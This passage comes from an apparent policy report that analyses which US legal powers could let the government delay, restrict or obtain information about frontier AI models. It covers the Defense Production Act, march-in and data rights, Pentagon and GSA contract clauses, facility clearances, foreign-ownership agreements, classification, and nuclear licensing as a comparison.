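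The allocation power comes closer, because an allocation directive under the Commerce regulations can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit the use of particular services or facilities. Read literally, that could cover a model launch. The government has already used the power to make goods wait for official approval. In April 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency held exports of certain masks and medical gloves at the border while it decided whether to keep them in the country.

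The government would have difficulty using allocation to restrict a dangerous model, because allocation is a remedy for shortage. The Act allows the government to control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market only if the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defence, and defence needs can't otherwise be met without significant disruption. The regulations likewise reserve allocation for cases where priority orders would not secure enough supply or would badly disrupt the economy. Unlike masks in 2020, a dangerous model isn't scarce, since copying it costs almost nothing, and the danger is that too many people will have it.

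Chips are scarce, so the government would have a stronger legal case for capping the number that the company could use to serve the model. A cap might reduce a worldwide launch to a small one. It would not affect published weights, and a judge might well ask why a measure meant to address a shortage applied to only one company's most dangerous product.

In June 2026, the government used export-control authority rather than the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic cut off access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war*, a Washington Examiner opinion article that calls the move legally dubious. The choice weakly suggests that officials didn't see the Act's allocation power as the easiest way to block the models.

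| Decision | Priority order | Allocation | Information power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | No | Arguably, but untested | No |
| Require or change safeguards | No, if the company keeps to its regular terms | Arguably, as a condition | No |
| Withdraw a deployed model | No | Arguably, but not published weights | No |
| Obtain test results and incident reports | No | No | Yes |
| Redirect computing power or model access to the state | Yes, for services the company sells | Yes, in a shortage | No |

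### The 2023 reporting order

In October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the information power in Title VII to make developers of the largest AI models report to the Commerce Department. Until the department set its own threshold, the order covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, or 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Companies had to report planned and current training runs, who held the model weights, how the weights were protected, and the results of *red-team tests*, in which testers try to make a model do harm.

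The order specifically required companies to report the results of any tests of whether a model made biological weapons easier to develop or use. If the model on the campus was big enough, the company would have had to report its failed test. It could then have released the model anyway, because the order did not require models to pass.

Even this reporting duty drew complaints of overreach from Republicans. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports, but had not finalised it when Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025. The rescission ended the duty but did not change the statute, so a later president could reimpose it. Rozenshtein points out that the precedent makes it harder for a company to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all, though that wouldn't make every demand under the Act lawful.

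### Whether the Act is in force

Most of the Act expires unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times. These provisions lapsed at the start of October 2025. *Public Law 119-37*, signed on 12 November 2025, revived them until 30 January 2026, and the annual defence authorisation act, Public Law 119-60, then extended them to 30 September 2026. According to the Congressional Research Service, members of Congress had proposed amendments on subjects such as fossil fuels and housing.

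Its status since then is less clear. On 22 October 2026 Trump said that the government would use the Act to spend $150 million on gasoline and diesel production, according to CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act*, so the administration evidently regards at least the funding powers as available. If the Act was extended again, the stopgap funding law signed on 2 September most likely did it. *CR Funds Agencies at FY 2026 Levels Through Dec. 11* (Smith 2026) reports that this law extended some other expiring authorities until 11 December. If it also extended the Defense Production Act, the Act will lapse again on that date unless Congress renews it.

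A lapse would suspend the power to issue new priority and allocation orders under the Act, along with the power to collect information that supported Biden's reporting order. The protection from liability and the review of foreign takeovers don't expire. The Pentagon would keep a narrower power under the Selective Service Act, which lets the president place compulsory orders for the armed forces. But that law covers "articles or materials", and a court might not count access to an AI model as either.

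## Data rights, march-in rights and contract terms on use

The government also gets rights over technology by paying for it, without needing an emergency statute. When it funds research, it gets rights over the resulting patents. When it buys technology, it gets a licence to the software and data the contractor delivers, and it can negotiate how it may use them.

### March-in rights

Until 1980 the US government usually owned the inventions from research it funded, and it licensed few of them. The Bayh-Dole Act let universities and small businesses keep the patents, and presidents later extended similar terms to large companies. In exchange, the government may use each invention free of charge. It also has a *march-in right*, the power to make the patent owner license the invention to someone else. If the owner refuses, the agency that funded the research can grant the licence itself.

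The Act (35 U.S.C. 203) allows this on four grounds:

1. The owner has not taken effective steps to bring the invention into practical use, or is not expected to take them within a reasonable time.
2. The owner and its licensees are not meeting a health or safety need.
3. They are not meeting a requirement for public use in federal regulations.
4. The owner never obtained the promise of American manufacturing that the Act requires for some exclusive licences, or a licensee has broken it.

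The march-in procedure is slow. The agency first asks the owner to comment within 30 days. If the agency goes ahead, it sends a formal notice, and the owner has another 30 days to object. If the two sides disagree about the facts, the owner can bring a lawyer, present witnesses and question the agency's witnesses. The owner can then appeal to the Court of Federal Claims, and on the first and third grounds the agency can't act until the appeals are over.

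No agency appears to have completed this process by December 2026. The best-known petitions went to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which refused them all:

| Product | Complaint | Why NIH refused |
|---|---|---|
| CellPro's stem-cell device (1997) | A court had found that it infringed patents held by Johns Hopkins University, and CellPro wanted a licence | Hopkins and its licensee, Baxter, were bringing their own device to market, and patients could still get CellPro's |
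| Norvir, an HIV drug (2004 and 2013) | Abbott had raised the price by 400% | The drug was on the market, and prices were a matter for Congress |
| Fabrazyme, for a rare genetic disease (2010) | Contamination at a factory had forced doctors to ration it | No other company could get a version approved in time to help |
| Xtandi, a prostate cancer drug (2016 and 2023) | It cost several times as much as in other rich countries | It was widely available, and the process would take too long to lower the price effectively |

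The Norvir and Xtandi petitions relied on the Act's definition of practical application, under which the public must be able to get an invention's benefits "on reasonable terms". Campaigners think these terms include price. Birch Bayh and Bob Dole, the senators the Act is named after, wrote in 2002 that they didn't. In December 2023 the Commerce Department's standards institute published a draft framework that would have let agencies consider price when deciding whether to march in. The Biden administration left office without finalising it.

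The most aggressive recent attempt to use march-in rights came in August 2025, when Harvard was already in court with the Trump administration over research funding. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to the university, accusing it of breaching its obligations on federally funded patents. He announced that his department was starting the march-in process and gave Harvard about four weeks to list the patents. Harvard called this retaliation. No compulsory licence seems to have followed.

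Patent owners have little reason to fear march-in over the price of a drug that patients can get, because NIH has told them several times that it won't use the power in that case. Abbott kept its price increase after NIH refused to act. Defenders of march-in argue that the threat alone lowers prices, because a patent owner who fears a compulsory licence will charge less. This is hard to disprove, since a deterred owner never attracts a petition.

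The argument is more convincing for supply than for prices. By the time NIH ruled on CellPro's petition, the patent owners had accepted terms that let CellPro keep supplying its device until regulators approved Baxter's. The petition may have encouraged them to do so. The march-in right might therefore discourage an owner from leaving patients without a product, but there is little sign that it lowers prices.

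### Why patents are a poor handle on weights

March-in rights apply only to inventions that are or may be patentable. An AI company can patent a training method, but the weights are only numbers, which it protects by keeping the file secret. It can also keep the training method secret.

The invention must also come from federally funded research. The government's 20% contribution to the campus paid for buildings and equipment, so it probably wouldn't give the government any rights over inventions made there. Even direct funding of AI development may not give it these rights, because the funding can come through "other transactions", flexible agreements that fall outside the Bayh-Dole Act. The Pentagon has used these agreements to pay several frontier AI companies for prototypes.

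If the government marched in on a training method, a competitor would get permission to use it. The competitor would still need chips, training data and people who know how to make the method work, much as another drug company would have needed years of trials to replace Fabrazyme. A compulsory licence also only adds users, so it can't stop the company on the campus from releasing the model that failed its biological-risk test, and it might help a second company build a similar one.

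The government doesn't need march-in rights for its own use. It has a free licence to inventions it funded, and a separate law lets it use any patented invention, in which case the owner's only remedy is to sue for compensation.

### Who paid for development

*Government data rights* are the licences the government gets to technical data and software under its contracts. In defence contracts, the licence depends mainly on who paid to develop the technology.

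| Who paid | Licence | What the government may do |
|---|---|---|
| Government alone | Unlimited rights | Use, change, share or publish the material for any purpose |
| Both | Government-purpose rights | The same for government work, including sharing with other contractors, but no commercial use; usually becomes unlimited after five years |
| Company alone | Restricted rights for software, limited rights for technical data | Use it internally, with software generally on one computer at a time, and share it only in narrow cases |

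When the government and a company share the cost of developing a program, the government gets the same government-purpose rights whether it paid 5% or 95%, unless the parties negotiate something else. But officials look at who paid for each of the smallest separable parts of a product, so a company can keep tighter control of a module that it paid for alone. Development that a company charges to its general overheads counts as privately funded, even if the government later covers some of those overheads through the prices it pays.

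Suppose the Pentagon orders a new model for its intelligence analysts, and the contract requires the company to deliver all of it.

| Piece | All public money | Mixed money | All private money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training code | Unlimited | Government-purpose, except for modules the company paid for alone | Restricted |
| Training data | Unlimited for data created under the contract | Government-purpose for data that both paid to create | Limited |
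| Weights | Probably unlimited | Probably government-purpose | Probably restricted or limited |
| Results of tests that the contract ordered | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |

The government gets unlimited rights in any test data that a contract specifically orders, regardless of who paid for the technology. An agency that wants to read and share the results of a biological-risk test should therefore order the test in the contract. If the company ran the test for its own purposes, the government may have no right to see the results. Companies license or collect much of their training data from third parties, and the government can't get more rights in that data than the company can grant.

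The entries for weights are guesses because weights don't fit the rules' definitions. The rules define software as programs, source code and related material, and exclude databases. Weights are useless without a program to run them, but they also determine what that program does. A carefully drafted contract would define weights separately and specify the licence.

Fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task, makes it harder to tell who paid for which part of a model. Suppose a company spends $2 billion of its own money on a model and the Pentagon pays $20 million to adapt it to intelligence reports. If the adaptation changes numbers throughout the model, the part the Pentagon paid for is hard to separate from the rest. If the company stores the changes in a small separate file, called an adapter, the Pentagon could get unlimited rights in that file, but the adapter doesn't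 work without the company's model.

A right to use a model's weights is worth little unless the government has a copy. If the contract requires the company to deliver one, government-purpose rights let the government run the model on its own chips or hire another contractor to run it. It could keep using the model even if all the company's researchers left. The company could still sell the model to others, because it remains the owner and the government holds a licence. With unlimited rights, the government could also publish the weights.

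### A model sold as a service

Most of this scheme does not apply when the government buys a commercial product. The main defence clauses on data and software cover products, services and software that are "other than commercial" (Federal Register, 2024). For commercial software, the Pentagon generally takes the licence the company offers the public, provided the licence is consistent with federal law and meets the department's needs.

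Frontier models are commercial products that companies train mostly with private money and sell as a service. The weights stay on the company's servers, so there may be no software to deliver. An agency could therefore spend $100 million a year on access to a model and still have no claim to its weights. The agency's rights to use the model depend almost entirely on the contract.

Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* describes growing tension between the Pentagon and AI developers in late 2025 over intellectual property and over who decides what the developers' AI may be used for. In January 2026 the Pentagon tried to settle the question of permitted use for all its suppliers at once.

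### "Any lawful use"

The Pentagon issued three memoranda on AI and data on 9 January, according to Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026). R Street's *Tech leader* quotes the passage on contracts, which requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications" and gives its acquisition chief 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

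A usage policy lets the supplier prohibit things that the law allows. An "any lawful use" clause removes that power and leaves the law as the only limit, which matters most where the law sets few limits. The clause also lets Pentagon lawyers decide first whether an operation is lawful. A supplier that disagrees would have to raise a contract dispute, and the usual federal terms require a contractor to keep performing during the dispute.

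Anthropic refused this term. Other companies were more willing. *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* (Toh and Mullins 2026) reports that these companies' deals appear to give the Pentagon more control over how it uses their models, but that it is still unclear whether the Pentagon has found an adequate replacement for Anthropic's models. A customer with wide permission to use a model may still depend heavily on the only company that can supply or improve it.

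It is less clear whether the Pentagon has turned the phrase into one standard clause. Its contracting office sent out template language on 20 October 2026, but that was for a different White House policy, which requires models that agencies buy to be truthful and politically neutral (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*).

The administration's national security memorandum NSPM-11 also directs defence and intelligence leaders to terminate contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with the memorandum's policies, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*. Termination is a serious threat to a company that depends on defence contracts, but for one with hundreds of millions of commercial users it is more like losing one large customer.

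### The General Services Administration's clause

The General Services Administration (GSA) negotiates contracts that agencies across the government use, so its standard terms apply far beyond the military. Its first draft of an AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (March 2026), gave the government an "irrevocable, royalty-free, non-exclusive license" to use a company's AI system for the length of the contract "for any lawful Government purpose". The clause would override any conflicting terms set by the company.

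The draft went further than the Pentagon's phrase in one respect, providing that a system "must not refuse to produce data outputs or conduct analyses" because of the supplier's discretionary policies. Under the next sentence, however, the rule did not require anyone to retrain a model or alter its weights.

These two sentences treat safeguards differently depending on where a company puts them. Many companies run a separate filter that checks questions and answers, and the draft would have made them switch that filter off when it enforced company policy. A refusal trained into the model itself would probably have survived, because removing it usually means changing the weights. A company that expected this rule could have moved its policies from the filter into the model's training.

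The March draft would have given the government more rights over custom work than the defence rules do. Agencies would have owned any fine-tuned version made specifically for them. The company would have kept the base model but had to delete its copies of the fine-tuned version when the contract ended.

Another problem was that the company signing the contract often isn't the one that made the model. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm would have been responsible for a frontier developer's compliance, even though its only agreement with the developer might be standard online terms that it can't negotiate.

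Companies objected strongly, and GSA published a much narrower draft on 17 June. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) explains that the draft's licence covered only the purposes and scope of the contract, and only features the company already sold commercially. The draft also stated that contractors need not disclose source code, model weights or trade secrets.

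GSA issued the final text at the end of September as a *class deviation*, a change to its purchasing rules that takes effect before formal rulemaking. Officials could use it in new contracts immediately, and it became mandatory on 19 October. Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes the changes since June and mentions no return to the "any lawful Government purpose" licence, so the narrower licence probably stands. Formal rulemaking, with another round of public comment, is still to come.

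The final clause gives the government some useful rights as a customer:

- It may run its own automated tests on the model for safety, bias, truthfulness and anything else it chooses.
- The contractor must report within seven days any material change that significantly weakens safety guardrails.
- The government may suspend its use of the model "at any time". The June draft had allowed this only until the contractor fixed the problem.

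The clause also overrides conflicting company policies and terms of service, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, told FedScoop that the clause's requirement to make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity leaves officials some room to "force the hand of a vendor" (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). But Anex-Ries thought the final version was much less open to political abuse than the earlier ones.

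The financial penalty is small. If the government terminates an order for cause, the contractor may have to pay the cost of removing the system, but Will reports that this payment is capped at 25% of the order's value.

### What paying for the model buys

Suppose a federal agency buys access to the failed model from the campus under GSA's clause. The agency can test the version it uses for biological risk and, if the result is alarming, immediately stop its staff from using the model, but everyone else can keep using it. The agency may also learn of the danger late, because it has the right to test the model it has bought but not one the company is still preparing to release.

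| Decision | March-in right | Data rights | Terms on use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | No | No | No |
| Require or change safeguards | No | Only on the government's own copy | Only for government users |
| Withdraw a deployed model | No | No | Only from government use |
| Obtain test results and incident reports | No | Yes, for tests that the contract orders | The government's own tests, and notice of weaker guardrails |
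| Redirect computing power or model access to the state | Only a licence to a patented method | Yes, for a model whose weights the company must deliver | Model access within the contract, but no priority over other customers |

These rules don't prevent an agency from making a large research award or purchase conditional on the company holding back any model that fails an agreed test. But the company has to want the money enough to accept. Industry objections stopped GSA from getting a broad licence for its own use, and a promise about what a company sells to the rest of the world would cost that company far more.

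## Facility clearances and foreign-ownership agreements

A *facility clearance* is the US government's finding that a company may hold classified information. A company needs one, along with approval for its staff, before it can see such information under a government contract. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Pentagon, makes this finding for most defence work. Managers of a cleared company take on duties under the clearance, and if the company has foreign owners, it may have to change who sits on its board.

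The rules for facility clearances are in title 32, part 117 of the Code of Federal Regulations. To get a clearance, a company needs an agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it for work that requires access to classified information. The government therefore can't use a clearance to control an AI company that doesn't want classified work.

### Duties of a cleared company

A cleared company must appoint a senior manager accountable for the facility, a security officer, and an official who runs a programme to detect *insider threats* (employees who might leak secrets or do damage). One person can hold more than one of these posts, but each holder needs a personal clearance. DCSA either requires other directors, executives and large shareholders with influence over the company to hold clearances or lets the board formally exclude them from classified information.

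Facility clearances give the government some say over who runs a company, because a senior manager who permanently loses a personal clearance has to give up the post or the company loses its facility clearance. An AI company could limit this effect by putting its classified work in a subsidiary with a separate manager, though DCSA can require the parent to hold a clearance too.

The company must tell the FBI about possible espionage or sabotage. It must tell DCSA about lost secrets, suspicious approaches to cleared staff and changes of ownership. It also inspects itself at least once a year. DCSA also reviews the company, sometimes unannounced, and its inspectors may examine any area under the company's control.

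These rights of entry are strong, but they exist to protect classified information. Inspectors on the AI campus could ask who entered a secure room, but the rules wouldn't entitle them to the biological-risk results for a commercial model. The Pentagon can also examine a cleared contractor's equipment after some cyberattacks, but only to learn whether the attackers took information created by or for the Pentagon. That purpose wouldn't normally cover the theft of a commercial model's weights.

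A clearance can still help officials to understand a model. According to Anthropic's complaint against the government, reproduced in *Anthropic sues over supply chain risk designation*, the company became the first frontier developer to work with the Department of Energy on evaluating a model in a Top Secret environment in 2024. Checking a model's answers about weapons may require secret knowledge, so some tests are possible only with cleared staff, but the company has to agree to the test.

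### Five arrangements for foreign owners

A company is under *foreign ownership, control or influence* (FOCI) if a foreign interest has power over its management that could expose secrets or disrupt classified work. This power can come from loans, contracts and foreign income as well as shares. The company declares its foreign ties on a standard form and must notify DCSA when it starts negotiating a takeover by a foreign interest.

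Suppose a Gulf investment fund buys shares in the company on the campus, and the company also does classified work. If the fund holds 8% of the votes and can't elect a director, a board resolution may be enough. If the fund holds 25% and has a board seat, the company would probably need a security control agreement. If the fund holds 60%, the company would need one of the three strongest arrangements. DCSA's *Mitigation Agreements* sets out the terms, and 2023 slides from NDIA, a defence industry association, add some detail on directors.

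| Arrangement | Foreign owner's position | Who joins the board | What the foreign owner gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | Can't elect a director | Nobody; the existing board adopts the resolution and certifies it every year | Access to secrets, but none of its votes |
| Security control agreement | Has a board seat but not control | At least one cleared US citizen, an *outside director*, whom DCSA approves | Any say over classified work |
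| Special security agreement | Controls the company | Three DCSA-approved outside directors, who outnumber the owner's one or two representatives, and one or two cleared executives | A board majority and any say over classified work |
| Proxy agreement | Controls the company | Three cleared US citizens, whom DCSA approves as *proxy holders* | Its votes and almost all management decisions |
| Voting trust | Controls the company | Three trustees on the same terms | The same, plus legal title to its shares |

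Outside directors, proxy holders and trustees must have no previous connection with the company or its foreign owner. Under a special security agreement, the company may need a separate government finding before it can access Top Secret and other highly sensitive material. A company under a proxy agreement or voting trust doesn't need this finding, so a foreign owner that gives up more control allows the company to do more classified work.

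Under a proxy agreement, the foreign owner keeps the profits and can veto five things: selling a substantial part of the company's assets, pledging its assets or shares as security, merging, dissolving the company and filing for bankruptcy. Even an investor that owns every share has no control beyond these vetoes, which makes its position much like that of a government with a golden share. Three private citizens hold residual control, the power to decide anything not listed.

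A proxy agreement gives control of the company to the proxy holders, not to the government. DCSA approves or rejects the proxy holders, but the rules don't let it direct their business decisions. If proxy holders ran the company on the campus, they would have the final say on releasing the model that failed its biological-risk test, and they might release it.

### The security committee and the technology control plan

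All the arrangements except the board resolution require a *government security committee*, which is a permanent committee of the company's own board. Its members are the outside directors, proxy holders or trustees, along with any cleared executives on the board.

The committee oversees the company's handling of classified information and makes sure violations are investigated and reported. Management needs the committee chair's agreement to appoint or replace the security officer. The chair sends DCSA an annual report, which must include accidental breaches. According to DCSA's *FOCI Roles and Responsibilities*, the outside directors and proxy holders must tell the agency about any attempt they know of to violate the agreement. An ordinary government nominee has no such clear permission to pass on what the board hears.

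A *technology control plan* sets out how the company will keep foreign employees and visitors from information they aren't authorised to see, for instance with special badges, escorts and separate work areas. Another plan separates the company's email and networks from its foreign owner's. These measures would be awkward for an AI company, where one research team may include people from many countries.

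A government could adapt the security committee to oversee dangerous models. An agency would approve several independent directors, who would decide on releases, have a say in who runs safety testing, and report serious risks. This would address most of the weaknesses of a single government board seat. Defence companies with foreign owners accept such a committee because they want classified contracts, but an AI company may not want those contracts enough to accept one.

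### What losing a clearance costs

DCSA can invalidate a clearance, which stops the company from bidding for or winning new classified contracts. The company can keep working on existing ones if the agency that awarded them agrees. DCSA can also revoke the clearance if the company can't or won't protect classified information or follow the rules. The company must then return or dispose of all its classified material.

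The damage depends on how much of the company's revenue comes from classified work. The figures below are invented and assume that a third of each company's classified revenue depends on winning new contracts each year.

| | Defence contractor | AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Total yearly revenue | $200 million | $20 billion |
| Classified revenue | $180 million (90%) | $200 million (1%) |
| Loss from a one-year invalidation | $60 million (30%) | $67 million (0.3%) |
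| Yearly loss from revocation | $180 million (90%) | $200 million (1%) |

The defence contractor would do almost anything to keep its clearance. If the government threatened to revoke the AI company's clearance unless it held back a new model that would earn $2 billion a year, each month of delay would cost the company about $167 million. A delay of more than about five weeks would cost more than losing a year's classified revenue.

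This comparison may understate the threat, because other customers might get nervous. After the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, dozens of companies contacted it for guidance, and some asked about their rights to end their contracts. According to the complaint, hundreds of millions of dollars were at risk in the near term. But Amodei (2026) wrote in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that the designation did not affect the vast majority of customers. Losing a clearance would probably alarm customers less than the designation did, because it came with a public order to military contractors to stop doing business with Anthropic.

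The Pentagon does not seem to have used Anthropic's facility clearance against the company. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, when the disputed limits on Claude's use were already in place. According to the complaint, the clearance was still in force in March 2026.

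Officials may have left the clearance in place because they had no security breach to cite. They also wanted to keep using Claude during the phase-out, and revoking the clearance could have ended their access immediately. The same problem would arise with any supplier the government can't quickly replace.

### AI companies and their foreign investors

It is hard to tell which AI companies hold facility clearances, partly because the rules forbid companies to advertise them. Agreements to put models on classified networks are easier to find. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands classified AI work with 8 companies, excluding Anthropic* (2026) lists the companies whose agreements the Pentagon announced on 1 May: SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle also operate large cloud data centres. Martin (2026) reports in *Pentagon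 inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* that the new systems will replace Claude on the classified networks.

A company with such an agreement doesn't necessarily have its own clearance, because a model developer can work through a cleared partner. For example, the Pentagon got its version of Claude through partners' platforms.

Foreign investors, including state funds, own parts of several leading AI companies. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment firm, has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and Japan's SoftBank is one of OpenAI's largest shareholders. Anthropic still had its clearance in March 2026, after funds from Abu Dhabi, Qatar and Singapore had invested in it. DCSA evidently didn't consider these holdings a reason to remove the clearance, though it may have required a board resolution or other safeguards that neither side has published.

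A small foreign holding with no board seat normally calls for the mildest arrangement. But DCSA also considers whether a foreign government owns the investor and whether the company depends on foreign loans or income. An AI company that borrowed heavily from a Gulf state to build data centres there could depend on that state without selling it any stock. DCSA could then ask the company to change the loan or reduce its reliance on income from that country.

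A foreign purchase may also need approval from CFIUS, the committee that reviewed Nippon Steel's takeover of US Steel. DCSA's review runs in parallel with the CFIUS review, and DCSA can recommend a full CFIUS investigation if it can't agree on terms with the company.

### Ownership checks on unclassified contracts

Most of these checks have applied only to companies that handle classified information. Section 847 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2020 required the Department of Defense to extend them to unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million. The Department of Defense (2024) set out an internal policy for doing so, and on 7 May 2026 it proposed a rule that would bind contractors.

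The Defense Department's proposed rule would cover as many as 37,740 contractors and subcontractors, according to the law firm Wiley's *DOD Proposes Expanding FOCI Requirements to Cover Unclassified Contracts* (2026). The law firm Pillsbury calls that a nearly 20-fold expansion. Each company would have to disclose its foreign ties and its *beneficial owners*, the people who ultimately own or control it, and keep the information up to date. It would have 90 days to deal with any risk the government identified, according to Latham & Watkins' *DOD Proposes Rule Requiring Ownership and Control Disclosures for Most Awards*.

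AI companies mostly sell the Pentagon commercial services, which the rule generally exempts. But a senior official could remove the exemption from a contract that posed a potential risk because of "sensitive data, systems, or processes" (Covington, *Congress Considers Further FOCI Reforms as DoW Moves to Expand Disclosure Requirements*, 2026). A frontier model that works with military data could easily meet that description. Procurement groups complained that the exemption was unclear and that the rule could delay purchases (Law360, *DOD Urged To Clarify Foreign Owner Rule For Contract Bidders*).

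The comment period on the proposed rule closed on 6 July 2026. By then, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence act included a provision to lower the threshold to $500,000. Under either version, the government would learn more about who owns an AI company, but nothing about what its models can do.

### What the clearance covers

If the company on the campus held a facility clearance, DCSA could inspect its secure rooms, but the company could still release the failed model unless the model's weights were classified.

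| Decision | Facility clearance | Foreign-ownership agreement | Classified weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay a release | No | No | Yes |
| Require or change safeguards | Only security for classified information | Only barriers between the foreign owner and classified work | Yes, on who may use the model and where |
| Withdraw a deployed model | No | No | Only from users the government can reach |
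| Obtain test results and incident reports | Security incidents, but not model tests | Ownership changes and breaches of the agreement | Only if the contract requires them |
| Redirect computing power or model access to the state | No | No | No |

### If the weights were classified

Knowingly releasing a model with classified weights to the public could be a crime, so classification could deter a release more strongly than a golden share. But under the Code of Federal Regulations, the government can classify only information that it owns or controls, or that was produced by or for it, so it can't classify something just because it is dangerous. Information that a company develops outside a classified contract must also incorporate secrets the company had already received.

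The failed model on the campus doesn't meet these conditions, because the company trained it with its own data for its own customers. Even if a golden share gave the government some control over the weights, they would contain no government secrets. If the company fine-tuned a copy on classified intelligence reports, the government could probably classify the copy, but the original would remain commercial. The Pentagon could probably classify a new model's weights from the start if it ordered the model under a classified contract, because the company would be producing them for the government.

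The case is harder if officials give the company secret information about how terrorists might make a pathogen, so that it can train the model to refuse requests for help making one. The government could argue that the finished weights incorporate the secret. A company that feared losing its commercial product this way might decline the information, which would make its model less safe.

The Atomic Energy Act lets the Department of Energy classify some privately generated nuclear information. In 1979, the government relied on the Act to get a court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb. It dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A model that could work out bomb designs might raise the same issue, although it is unclear whether the model's weights would count as the information they can produce. There is no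 equivalent rule for privately generated information about biological weapons.

Classification would also burden the company, which could no longer sell the model to the public and could let only cleared staff work on the weights. Foreign researchers can get access only in rare cases, and never to Top Secret material. A company would probably accept these limits only for a model that the government had paid for. The results of the failed test might be classified too, in which case the company couldn't warn a competitor that was about to release a model with the same flaw.

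## Operating licences in nuclear power and telecommunications

An *operating licence* is a permission that everyone in an industry needs and that lasts only while the holder keeps to its conditions. By contrast, only companies that want classified work need a facility clearance. The regulator that issues an operating licence can inspect the holder, change the conditions or withdraw the licence.

A one-off approval gives officials less control than an operating licence. Once a city has approved a building, the developer can put it up and the city loses most of its leverage. Suppose the company on the campus fixed its failed model and released it under a one-off approval, and a month later users found a way around the biology filters. The government would need some other power to act. Under an operating licence, it could order better filters or suspend the service until the company had them.

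### How a reactor licence works

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) originally licensed reactors for 40 years and has been granting 20-year extensions, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the GAO. Each licence has an appendix of *technical specifications*, which set the limits within which the plant must run (explained for lay readers in Lochbaum's *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #5*, 2013). These limits come from the plant's safety analysis. In an example from the NRC, if the analysis assumes a maximum coolant pressure of 1,325 pounds per square inch, that figure becomes the limit.

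If a US reactor exceeds a safety limit, the operator must shut it down and can't restart it without authorization from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (eCFR). The licence also sets limits for equipment. If one of two backup generators breaks, the operator typically has to repair it within 72 hours or begin shutting down the reactor. Because the licence already requires the shutdown, no official has to weigh the consequences and decide to order it.

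Operators change their plants too often for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to review every change. Rule 50.59 (eCFR) lets an operator change the plant or its procedures without the commission's prior approval, unless the change alters the technical specifications or meets any of a list of criteria. For example, an operator needs a licence amendment if the change would make an accident more than minimally more frequent or make a new type of accident possible. The operator applies these criteria itself and keeps records that inspectors can check.

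Operators must phone the commission about emergencies within an hour and about various lesser events within eight hours. A written report usually follows within 60 days. Resident inspectors work at each plant full time, and visiting teams add specialist checks. Staff at a typical plant write several thousand reports a year about conditions that need attention, so the inspectors see only a sample of them.

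The commission may take no formal action on minor problems, although the operator still has to fix them. For serious problems, it can fine the operator or change, suspend or revoke its licence. By 2004 it had ordered an operating plant to shut down only once in 28 years.

### Peach Bottom

On 24 March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) heard that control-room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. A week later it ordered the plant's one running reactor to shut down within 36 hours (the other was already off for refuelling). NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) states that operators had slept or been inattentive on various shifts for at least five months, and that managers either knew or should have known.

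The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shut down the Philadelphia Electric Company's plant because it no longer had "reasonable assurance" that the company would run it safely, in the words of the NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988). There had been no accident, and the commission didn't have to show that one was close. The company had to produce a detailed plan for complying with the rules before it could ask to restart, and it waited about two years for permission.

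The shutdown cost far more than the fines. The commission proposed a record $1.25 million penalty for the company and $500 to $1,000 for each of 33 operators, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million*. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* put the total cost of the shutdown, including plant modifications and replacement electricity, at about $250 million, or 200 times the company's fine.

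Inspection worked less well than enforcement. The commission already had inspectors at American plants, but a tip exposed the sleeping, as the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed* reported. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers* contrasts the 1987 order with the commission's much milder response in 2007, when the sleepers at Peach Bottom were security guards. A sleeping guard is arguably less dangerous than a sleeping reactor operator, which may explain some of the difference.

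### Davis-Besse

In spring 2001, inspections at a South Carolina plant found large cracks running around several nozzles, the tubes that carry control rods through a reactor's lid. A nozzle that cracked all the way round could break off and let the coolant escape. That August the Nuclear Regulatory Commission asked the operators of the most susceptible reactors to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why it was safe to wait. Inspecting the nozzles meant shutting down the reactor, and FirstEnergy, which owned the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March 2002.

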